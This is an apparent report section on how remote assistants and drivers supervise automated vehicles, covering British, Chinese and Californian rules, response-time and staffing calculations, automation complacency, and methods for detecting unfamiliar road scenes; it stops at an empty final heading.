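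Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a trip in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it needs a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. The Act leaves the details of licensing to later regulations. It sets no ratio of staff to vehicles, no latency limit and no qualifications for remote staff. In 2025 the government said it would open a permit scheme for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

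Under a 2018 Act, if a self-driving vehicle causes a crash, its insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The victim therefore does not have to work out whether the software or a remote assistant made the error. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and the offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

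British police and courts cannot easily reach a remote driver in another country. In 2023, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament ban remote driving from abroad. It also thought that remote drivers should not be prosecuted for failures outside their control, such as a lost connection.

At the United Nations, separate bodies set the rules for vehicles and for drivers. In January 2026, the working party on automated vehicles agreed the text of a global regulation on automated driving systems, with a final vote due that June. The regulation goes beyond the motorway systems covered by Regulation 157. Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

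The road traffic body has been slower, partly because countries do not yet agree on terminology. An informal paper it discussed in 2024, described by Shi and colleagues, uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance. Other researchers use the term only for work such as dispatching and talking to passengers. Depending on the definition, a license requirement for "remote managers" could cover nearly all the staff at an operations center or almost none of those who influence the driving.

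### China's ratio

China is the only one of these jurisdictions that sets a national limit on how many vehicles each remote operator can oversee. Guidance that the Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 lets fully automated taxis run without anyone in the driver's seat in areas a city government has approved. Companies that run taxis this way must provide at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. These officers also need the professional qualifications for their type of transport work.

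Companies have since reported much higher numbers of cars per remote worker. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi developer, told investors in 2025 that one remote assistant could support about 20 cars, and that it was aiming for 30. This may not conflict with the guidance, because a company's "remote assistant" may not be the ministry's "remote safety officer", and cities approve services individually. But a fixed ratio can quickly become outdated, or companies can easily avoid it by using a different job title.

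The cities also set much of the law on liability. Under Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle pays when the vehicle is responsible for a crash, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A robotaxi company that runs its own fleet therefore usually pays first, whether its software or its staff was at fault.

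### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants and sets much stricter requirements for the drivers. A remote driver needs a state permit and must have held a valid license for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash. Anyone with a drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years is ineligible. The company must also explain how it will prevent errors caused by fatigue.

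Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, the same limit as for other truckers. California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no limit on their hours. An ordinary taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving, and it is hard to see why a remote driver should be allowed to work longer.

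A remote assistant needs only a valid driver's license and the company's own training and certification for the type of request being handled. The department told the committee that a foreign license counts, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can qualify. The company must tell the department how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, but the department does not set that number.

The safety case must also state the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and describe the tests showing that the service can cope with it. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey less information than this. The rules set no maximum latency and don't specify whether companies should report one-way or round-trip latency, a choice that could double the figure. The department can reject a safety case it finds inadequate. Its test for commercial service is whether the system poses an "unreasonable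 risk", a term the rules don't define, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The firm time limits concern emergencies and apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated telephone line so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters standing beside the car must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a voice device. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to send that instruction to its fleet. These limits are easy to check, and they address a real failure, since one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold during the San Francisco blackout. But they cover only how quickly a person answers or sends an instruction, so a company can meet them while its car continues to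 block a fire engine.

California also requires every remote assistant to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, which complicates the companies' claim that assistants only give advice. Wolf and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited by Shi and colleagues, call such a command "remote intervention" because it overrides the ADS without amounting to driving. An assistant could wrongly stop a car in a fast lane, which goes beyond offering information that the software may reject.

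The company faces most of the consequences when something goes wrong. It must prove that it can pay damages, through insurance, its own funds or a surety bond. Police can send it a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours. According to the committee's paper, the notice carries no penalty. But the department can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

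None of this settles who is liable when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. Under ordinary negligence law, an employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes at work. But the new rules also allow assistants to be contractors, in which case a court might have to decide whether the robotaxi company, the staffing company or both should pay.

### The fight over fixed ratios

State Senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, proposed firmer limits in SB 1246. His office's *No Driver, No Oversight?* said the bill would end "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". The main sponsor was the service workers' union SEIU. An early version required one remote operator for every three vehicles, and a version from May required one for every five. All of these operators would have had to hold a California license and work in the United States.

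Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Requiring one person for every five vehicles would have raised that number to 600 if all the cars were running, and to 300 if half were.

The argument for requiring a minimum ratio of operators to cars is that a car can get help only if an operator is free. Companies save money by keeping few people on duty, but some of the harm falls on the public when requests pile up. Inspectors can also check the ratio by counting operators and cars, without access to any software. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's bill analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people's awareness and decisions were best when they supervised five vehicles. People supervising only three tended to interfere unnecessarily. Operators could handle brief surges of up to nine vehicles before their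 performance fell markedly.

That research, however, concerns people who monitor vehicles. Waymo's agents respond to help requests from cars that nobody was watching, so the number of cars matters less than how often they request help and how long each response takes. A company with one assistant for every five cars could keep them waiting longer than a company with one for every 40 if the first company's cars needed help constantly. The committee objected that a ratio based on today's vehicles would soon be out of date, and the industry's trade association wanted to see how the 30-second rule worked first. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* also criticized the bill for treating remote drivers and remote assistants alike despite their very different tasks.

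In June, the committee recommended deleting the one-to-five ratio. By the July 1 hearing, the bill instead required enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls and incidents", according to California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). This is closer to what matters, but "immediately" is much harder to enforce than a fixed ratio. A version that CalMatters summarizes requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. That would help with an overloaded network, but not with a shortage of staff.

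Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to the San Francisco transportation authority's summary, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (SFCTA, 2026), companies will have to report their response times to the state every quarter and send a technician when emergency officials ask for one. If a car then blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, the company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold US licenses, but the summary lists no such requirement for remote assistants.

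### Licenses and disclosure

The difference matters because nearly all of the companies say their staff only assist. The surviving rule therefore does not apply to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, although they were the main reason for the dispute. The committee thought remote assistants should not need a US license because they do not drive. It also warned that a California license requires residence in the state, and that the Supreme Court has generally been skeptical of residency requirements for jobs.

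Senator Edward J. Markey's office takes the opposite view, treating a US license as basic evidence that someone who influences a car knows the rules of the road. But a license is only a rough proxy for that knowledge. Markey's office notes that Motional employs a few remote staff who cannot get a license because of a physical disability, and they may still know American traffic law well. Testing every assistant on local road rules, wherever they live, would address the safety concern more directly.

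It would not address the union's other concern. SEIU argues that automated vehicles are replacing human drivers in the United States and that the new jobs should therefore stay there. That is a reasonable argument about who should benefit from the technology, but it has little bearing on whether an agent in Arizona gives better answers than one abroad.

Markey wants companies to publish how often people intervene, because the public cannot otherwise judge how autonomous the cars are. The companies reply that the numbers are misleading, because a car may ask for confirmation it does not need, which would make a cautious company look worse than a reckless one. Waymo (2026) argued in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that even a recorded stop does not prove that the car needed help, and that only an expert reviewing each case could tell. Waymo disclosed its stoppage figures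 for the blackout but reserved its right to keep similar data in its quarterly reports confidential.

The objection is partly right, because the counts depend on how events are defined. The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The DMV no longer requires reports on "disengagements", in which the automated mode was switched off. It now requires reports on "immobilizations", in which a car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for one minute and leaves on an assistant's advice therefore appears in neither count. But these problems are a reason to publish clear definitions with the numbers rather than withhold the numbers, since even an imperfect count of blocked lanes is more useful to a city than none.

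### US federal law

Federal law does not settle most of these questions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and equipment, while the states license drivers, and remote assistance fits neither category neatly. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA and meet its vehicle safety standards. The agency has for years encouraged them to publish safety self-assessments, but Covington notes that these are voluntary and that the agency does not approve or comment on them.

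The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would make a safety case a federal requirement. As in California, such a document could cover remote assistance in detail without limiting latency or the number of vehicles per person. Markey's proposed bill is more specific and calls for a latency standard, but regulators would have little evidence for setting one, at least for remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found none that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

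Federal law also generally bars states from imposing vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. The California committee thought that this might invalidate the bill's requirement for a manual override in every driverless car. Covington raises the same doubt about the voice device and the light showing that the automated system is on. A firefighter beside a stopped car uses the voice device to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, so a successful challenge to it would remove part of one of the few measurable limits in American law.

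## Calculating the time and the staff that supervision needs

Lawmakers have mostly not set limits on response times. Calculating how far a car travels while a person responds, and how many people a fleet would need, can help them choose a limit, but several of the figures in these calculations are still guesses.

### The timing condition

A person can prevent a collision only if five steps fit into the time before the vehicle reaches the hazard:

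detection + request + transmission + human response + maneuver < time to hazard

Detection is the time the software takes to recognize that it has a problem. The request step includes finding a free operator if the help is remote. Transmission includes both sending video to the operator and sending a command back. This step does not apply to a driver in the seat.

The time to a stationary hazard is the distance divided by the speed. A car braking at a rate a from a speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. Without braking, it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so v/2a is the time to enter for the maneuver. With firm braking at 6 m/s², this is 1.1 seconds at 30 mph and 2.4 seconds at 65 mph.

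The table converts the steps into distances. The takeover time is 2.72 seconds, an average from experiments with drivers in the seat. The round-trip delay is 0.5 seconds, twice Waymo's median one-way delay for its agents abroad. The times for detection and the request are set to zero, which favors the humans.

| | 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 65 mph (29.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 14.5 m |
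| Human response, 2.72 s | 36 m | 79 m |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 15 m | 70 m |
| **Total for a driver in the seat** | 51 m | 149 m |
| **Total for an equally quick remote driver** | 58 m | 164 m |
| **Total for software that brakes after 0.35 s** | 20 m | 81 m |

If a car traveling at 30 mph comes upon a ladder 40 meters ahead, software that recognizes the ladder can stop the car with 20 meters to spare. A driver in the seat would start braking about 3.5 meters before the ladder and hit it at 26 mph. A remote driver's command would arrive after the collision. A perfect network would save only 6.7 of the 58 meters that a remote driver needs. The vehicle therefore has to handle emergencies itself, however good the connection or the operator.

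People can still make decisions when the vehicle has time to wait for an answer. If a car at 30 mph detects a closed lane 150 meters ahead and needs 45 meters to stop gently, at 2 m/s², it has almost eight seconds to get an answer before it has to slow down. At 65 mph a gentle stop takes 211 meters, so the same car would have to brake at once and request advice afterwards. To get advice without stopping, a vehicle on a highway needs earlier notice, for example from a map or from another vehicle that has already passed the closure. Once a vehicle has stopped in an acceptable place, a person can take a minute to judge whether a police officer is waving it through.

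### Asking before the hazard appears

Some researchers think that people could also help in emergencies if the vehicle alerted them early enough. In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) discuss the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The vehicle was traveling at 43 mph when its lidar first detected her, six seconds before the impact, but for 4.7 of those seconds its software could not confidently identify her. The researchers argue that a remote operations system could have used that time.

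By the timing condition, braking from 43 mph takes 1.6 of the six seconds, and a half-second round trip and a 2.72-second response take another 3.2. That leaves just over a second for the software to detect its own uncertainty, send a request and connect to a free operator. The operator would then have to understand a dark road as quickly as the average driver already sitting in the car. This is conceivable, but nobody should rely on it. Hampshire and colleagues themselves write that asking a single remote driver to step in during a sudden event "is not viable".

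Hampshire and colleagues propose collecting the human answers in advance. The vehicle's software would estimate the chance that the vehicle will need help in the next 10 to 30 seconds. If the chance were high enough, a control center would simulate several ways the scene could develop and show them to several people in driving simulators. The vehicle would store their responses and, if one of the simulated situations occurred, use the matching response at once. In laboratory work they cite, groups of people and a learning system together responded in under 0.3 seconds.

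That work used simple, fully controlled problems, as the researchers acknowledge, and far more can happen on a street. The method also requires the software to predict the problem and simulate something close to it. A pedestrian whom the software keeps misidentifying might not appear in any of the simulations. Answers prepared in advance could be useful for familiar difficulties such as a busy merge, but they are least likely to exist for situations that engineers did not anticipate.

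### Remote driving only where the car can stop itself

The same arithmetic applies when the wireless link fails, except that nobody can respond. A remotely driven car that brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second without a connection needs 22 meters to stop from 30 mph and 85 meters from 65 mph. One long-standing safety concept requires the remote driver to keep a "free corridor" of that length ahead of the car. Other concepts slow the car when the network is poor, which shortens the corridor it needs.

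A car that brakes hard can be hit from behind even when the road ahead is clear. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if its gap is at least its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. Under these conditions, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front. The simulations mentioned earlier, from *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025), covered about 186,000 starting scenes based on recorded traffic. In them, immediate hard braking to a standstill led to high collision rates in cities. Real drivers might notice trouble earlier than the simulated ones, but many current designs for remote driving use this kind of braking as their fallback.

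Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk maneuver without the remote link. The automated driving system (ADS) cannot serve as the backup, because a remote driver is useful mainly outside the ADS's operational design domain (ODD). They would give remote operation its own ODD, limited to the conditions a dedicated stopping system can handle. In their example, the ADS can drive on a dry highway at up to 80 km/h (50 mph), the stopping system also works in rain, and neither can handle snow. A remote operator could take over when it starts to rain. An authority might allow the vehicle on that highway in summer but not in winter, however good the mobile coverage.

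This proposal removes much of the appeal of remote driving. Companies often present remote driving as a way to operate cars wherever the driving software cannot, but under this proposal a car could be driven remotely only where other software can at least stop it properly. Brettin and colleagues concede that a vehicle with such a stopping system is in effect a Level 4 vehicle, because no person remains to take over if something goes wrong. A company that turned to remote driving because Level 4 was too difficult would therefore have to build a form of Level 4 first.

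The usual reply is that stopping is easier than driving, because the system only has to reach a reasonable place to halt without hitting a worker, rather than find its way through the construction site. This is plausible, although the hardest places to drive are often also the hardest places to stop. British guidance on remote operation, BSI Flex 1886, already calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving capability to perform a minimal risk maneuver, and warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. Germany's ordinance on remote driving also requires such a function but does not specify its design in detail. Brettin and colleagues have not built or tested the function they propose, so their proposal establishes what remote driving would need, but not whether anyone can supply it at a reasonable price.

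### Staffing as a queue

A vehicle that can wait for help still needs an operator to provide it. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes the usual control center design, in which a manager may watch a whole fleet but an operator handles only one vehicle at a time. A fleet and its operators therefore form a queue, a kind of system mathematicians have studied since the early days of the telephone.

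A fleet differs from an ordinary call center because it contains a limited number of callers, and a car that is already waiting does not call again. Let N be the number of cars, c the number of agents, S the average time an agent spends on a request, and Z the average time a car drives between requests. If nobody ever had to wait, the average number of busy agents would be

N × S / (Z + S)

When this exceeds c, the agents cannot keep up, and the average wait is approximately

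N × S / c − Z − S

In this hypothetical example, 70 agents supervise 829 cars, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Waymo has said that it keeps 70 agents on duty, but the example does not describe its operation or any other company's.

| Each moving car asks every | Agents needed on average | Average wait | Cars driving | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 39 | Negligible | 790 | Almost none |
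| 5 minutes | 75 | About 25 seconds | 700 | 59 |
| 2 minutes | 166 | About 3.4 minutes | 280 | 479 |

A staff that seems generous when requests come every ten minutes is always behind when they come every five. The limit is one request every 5 minutes and 25 seconds. When requests come slightly less often than that, nearly every agent is busy but waits are still short, and a manager would have little warning that the limit was close.

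When the load exceeds capacity, the queue levels off only because stopped cars send no new requests. In an ordinary call center, it would keep growing. At one request every two minutes, more than half of the fleet is waiting, perhaps in traffic lanes. The example assumes that every car stops until it gets an answer. Waymo says its cars usually resolve the question themselves before the agent replies, so a real fleet with these request rates might have far fewer cars stuck.

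### Published staffing estimates

Hampshire and colleagues used two standard models from telephone engineering. In the delay model, requests wait for a free operator. In the blocking model, a request that finds everyone busy goes unanswered. The share of requests that this happens to is given by the Erlang B formula,

B = (qᶜ / c!) / (1 + q + q²/2! + … + qᶜ/c!)

where q is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the average handling time. They assumed that driverless vehicles do a tenth of American driving, need help once every 11,000 miles and occupy an operator for ten minutes each time. To leave no more than one request in a thousand unanswered at the busiest hour, the New York area would need 103 remote operators and the Buffalo area 13.

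New York has over 17 times as much driving as Buffalo but would need only eight times as many operators. A center needs roughly q operators plus a safety margin proportional to the square root of q, so the margin shrinks relative to q as the center grows. This favors a few large centers over many small ones, and companies with big fleets over new competitors. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) similarly found that the best ratio of operators to trucks depended on fleet size, operating hours and how long trucks could wait. Demand also varied over the working day. A single legal ratio for every company would therefore overstaff some and understaff others.

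*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) studies a more urgent job, watching vehicles as they merge onto or along a highway. It uses traffic counts from August 1, 2018, to reconstruct a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. In this analysis, a merging vehicle needs a supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a set time h. The distance a vehicle can cover in that time is vh + ½ah², where v is its speed and a is its maximum acceleration.

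This rule cut the number of supervisors by more than 99% compared with one person in every vehicle. Letting automated vehicles change lanes to make room for each other further improved reliability, typically by a factor of several thousand. The approach is clever because it puts a person in place before the danger begins, so no time is lost finding an operator. But reliability here means the chance that a supervisor is available. Hickert and colleagues did not test whether a person watching a merge over a video link can prevent a crash, and the timing condition gives reason to doubt this at highway speed.

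### The inputs nobody knows

All of these calculations depend most on how often a vehicle needs help, and published values differ by a factor of thousands. Hampshire and colleagues took their rate from Waymo's 2018 report on disengagements in California. In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) used a rate from the same report to estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Because both estimates depend on this rate, neither independently confirms the other.

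Those disengagements did not include questions that a car sends while it keeps control. Waymo's recorded remote assistance stops in California in 2026 were about 54 times as frequent per mile as the disengagements. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, according to Hickert and colleagues. The table shows the average number of agents who would be busy at each rate if no car had to wait, for an illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars averaging 20 mph.

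| Rate | Miles between requests | Busy agents at 30 seconds per request | Busy agents at 10 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo test disengagements, 2018 | 11,000 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Waymo remote assistance stops, 2026 | 204 | About 1 | About 16 |
| Cruise remote interventions | 2.5 to 5 | 32 to 63 | 400 to 571 |

The rates in the table measure different events, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. An analyst can get almost any staffing figure by choosing which event to count and how long to assume each one takes. If Waymo's whole fleet stopped as often as its Californian cars, a car would stop about every 21 seconds. At 30 seconds each, these stops would occupy one or two agents, but Waymo has had about 70 on duty. The rest may be handling requests from cars that never stopped, working on much longer cases, checking cabins or waiting for a surge. Outsiders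 cannot tell which, because the companies publish neither the full number of requests nor how long each one takes.

Handling time is also uncertain because an operator who moves from one vehicle to the next has to understand a new street each time, and none of the models counts that effort separately. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of ways to guide vehicles through road works, leaves open how many vehicles one person can manage at once, and cites earlier researchers who wanted the effort of switching included. The averages also hide rare, long cases. An agent who spends 40 minutes with the police after a crash could have handled 80 ordinary requests in that time.

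The timing condition also depends on how long the software takes to detect that it needs help, which is unknown. It may take a tenth of a second when a lane is blocked, but it may never detect the need when it has misidentified an object.

### Why averages fail when the cause is shared

Simple queueing models assume that cars run into trouble independently. On that assumption, 70 agents are plenty for the illustrative fleet when each car requests help every ten minutes. On average, about 39 agents are busy. Random variation usually changes that number by about six in either direction, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once.

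If a power cut makes all 829 cars request help at once, the last car waits about five and a half minutes. If agents need two minutes to judge each dark intersection instead of 30 seconds, the last car waits 22 minutes, and the first cars to get an answer may already be requesting help again at the next signal. Answering every car immediately would require one agent per car, which would eliminate the savings that justified remote staffing.

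Hampshire and colleagues recognize the problem and give the example of a fallen tree, where the first vehicle to reach it and the vehicles behind all need help. They adjusted their estimates by letting the number of simultaneous requests vary more than it would by chance. With four times the usual variance, New York's requirement rises from 103 operators to 122, and Buffalo's from 13 to 18. This allowance is sensible for fallen trees but far too small for an event that affects a whole city, because they still treat the surge as a large fluctuation around a normal day.

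Tasks that arrive together can greatly increase the staff a remote center needs. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studied a center where each call for help creates a batch of tasks, as in the proposal to collect answers in advance. It used Cruise's 2018 disengagement rate, New York taxi mileage and one minute per task. With batches of about 500 tasks, the remote center becomes at least as economical as one person per car only by the time the fleet reaches 1,000 taxis. Assuming a 12-hour shift, such a fleet would keep only about 16 people busy on average, so nearly all of the staff would be there because the tasks arrive together.

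In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency order or a jammed network left all of them in need of a remote driver, the 19,072 operators who could support the entire country on an average day would not be enough for Boston alone, even if they were all on shift.

Hiring more people is therefore a poor defense against an event that leaves many cars needing help at once. Companies could instead apply one operator's decision about a fallen tree to every car that reaches it, but a hundred dark intersections with different traffic would each need a separate decision. Software could also put the most urgent cars first. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses compact messages from each vehicle to identify those likely to need an operator. Sorting the queue may get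 a car out of an ambulance's way sooner, but it does not reduce the total work. It is more dependable to make cars able to handle such an event without an operator, or to take them off the road before it overwhelms the center.

### Rarer failures and less prepared people

Better software reduces the number of requests, which eases the staffing problem but gives people less practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this effect in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to deal with the hardest cases but rarely sees them.

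Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose fine judgment of when and how strongly to act. When they take over, they may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether the process is behaving oddly or their own inputs were wrong. They also lose track of the current situation. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a Level 3 driver may get ten seconds.

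Bainbridge, citing 1950 work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That wording is stronger than the evidence supports, since observers in such experiments miss more signals as time passes, but not all of them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it should appear in people who supervise a nearly faultless car. One theory is that sustained watching uses up mental resources, in which case regular breaks should help. Another is that the task is too dull to hold attention, in which case a supervisor needs more to do.

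An alarm would let the person do something else until it sounds, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as a steering system might with a slowly deflating tire. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant if engineers cannot provide one and the possible damage is unacceptable. The timing condition leads to the same conclusion for cars.

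Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the most investment in training. People can practise rare events in simulators, but trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they can only teach general strategies for such faults. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

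Remote assistance partly solves the problem of operators becoming bored and out of practice, which Bainbridge's single control room did not. If a car needs help once every 11,000 miles, someone who drives it an average American distance would have to act about once every ten months. An agent who serves a whole fleet sees problems from hundreds of cars. In the illustrative queue, where each car requests help every ten minutes, an agent gets a request about every 53 seconds. This keeps the agent busy and in practice, but most of that practice may consist of confirming that a lane is open, which does little to prepare anyone for a flooded underpass.

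The most important counterargument is that rarer failures are good even if people handle each one worse. The rate of failures that nobody catches is

f × (1 − p)

where f is the rate at which the software fails and p is the share of failures that the person catches. Suppose the software improves tenfold and p falls from 90% to 50% because the supervisor has grown complacent. Uncaught failures still fall by half. If the supervisor originally caught 99%, however, the same improvement in software makes uncaught failures five times as common. Better automation can therefore make the combination of car and human more dangerous for a while, especially when the human was very good to begin with. Once the software has improved more than a hundredfold, even a supervisor who has stopped catching anything cannot make the result worse than it was at the start.

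The case that applies to a vehicle depends on how quickly p falls as f falls, and none of the timing or staffing models includes that relationship. The staffing models count a request as successful once a person is free to take it, even if that person gives the wrong answer.

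## Tests of whether a vehicle can recognize an unfamiliar situation

A charged fire hose lying across a street can look like flat debris. If a car's software classifies it as debris, the car may drive over it without requesting help. Having more remote operators or faster responses would not prevent this. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues note in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) that fire hoses have caused incidents. Flooded roads have too, and one led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

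A failure is recognized if the software detects that it cannot handle the scene while there is still time to slow down, stop or request help. In an unrecognized failure, the software misjudges the scene with high confidence and the car drives on. Level 3 takeovers and most remote assistance begin when the software requests help, so they can only help with recognized failures. Only a person already watching the road might catch an unrecognized failure.

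*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents that appear to include both obstructive stops and failures to stop. In Austin, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. In California, driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. A more sensitive detector might have stopped the cars in California, but it would also produce more stops like the one in Austin.

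### How detectors produce a warning

The simplest detectors use the driving software's own confidence. A network that identifies objects gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the detector raises a warning when the highest score is low. But networks often give high scores to objects unlike any in their training data.

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that a single confidence score misses. Engineers train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs differ, or run one network several times with random parts switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports that, in about 113,000 simulated drives, 15% of the tenth with the highest uncertainty ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination, compared with 1% of the tenth with the lowest. Uncertainty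 was therefore useful for ranking drives by risk, but 85% of the drives in the most uncertain tenth had none of these failures.

Other detectors measure how far a scene lies from the training data. Engineers record the numbers that a network computes internally for each training image, then check how unusual the numbers for a new image are. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

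Here x is the list of numbers for the new image, μ is the training average, and Σ describes how the training images vary around it. A small deviation counts heavily if the training images hardly vary in that direction. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a newer variant that uses distances between the internal numbers of large general-purpose vision models.

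A similar test uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary roads, it should rebuild an unfamiliar object badly. The difference between the original and rebuilt images, called the reconstruction error, serves as the warning score. The network may also badly rebuild harmless but intricate textures, such as wet leaves. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes an approach that combines this score with the Mahalanobis distance.

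A consistency check compares two sources that should agree. If the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects something solid where the camera software reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The same applies when lane lines do not match the map, or when the car's planned path changes abruptly from one moment to the next. These checks do not need examples of unfamiliar objects. They could help with a failure reported in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a simulator benchmark in which driving models ignored objects clearly visible in lidar data. But they cannot catch an error that both sources share, and an outdated map will trigger them wherever lanes have been repainted.

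Learned failure predictors are designed to predict failure directly. Engineers collect cases in which the driving software failed and train a second model to recognize what the software was computing just before each failure. This method is limited because the model learns only from kinds of failure that have already happened.

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can address a subtler problem, in which familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar context, such as traffic lights carried on the back of a truck. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) prompt such a model to label each scene "Anomaly" or "Normal". They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second, which would allow one or two checks a second alongside the driving software. However, one way of compressing the model to speed it up left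 it detecting only 10.6% of anomalies in video.

### What the scores measure

Nearly all these methods produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it triggers a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Researchers usually report three measures:

- **Area under the ROC curve (AUROC):** the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.
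- **False alarms at 95% detection:** the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the real ones.
- **Warning lead time:** the time between the first correct warning and the failure.

AUROC is the most popular metric, but it is also the easiest to misread because it does not depend on how rare failures are. When failures are rare, a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still raise thousands of false alarms for every real failure.

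Older benchmarks such as Fishyscapes (2019) scored detectors on whether they could mark the pixels of an unfamiliar object in a street image. They helped researchers compare methods, but a detector can score well for the wrong reason. Runwal and colleagues trained a detector on clean roads from one dataset and damaged roads from another, and it reached an AUROC of almost 1. They concluded that it had learned to distinguish the datasets, which came from different cameras and places, rather than to recognize damage. Even marking every unfamiliar object correctly does not show whether the car will drive badly around it.

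### Unfamiliar scenes and bad plans

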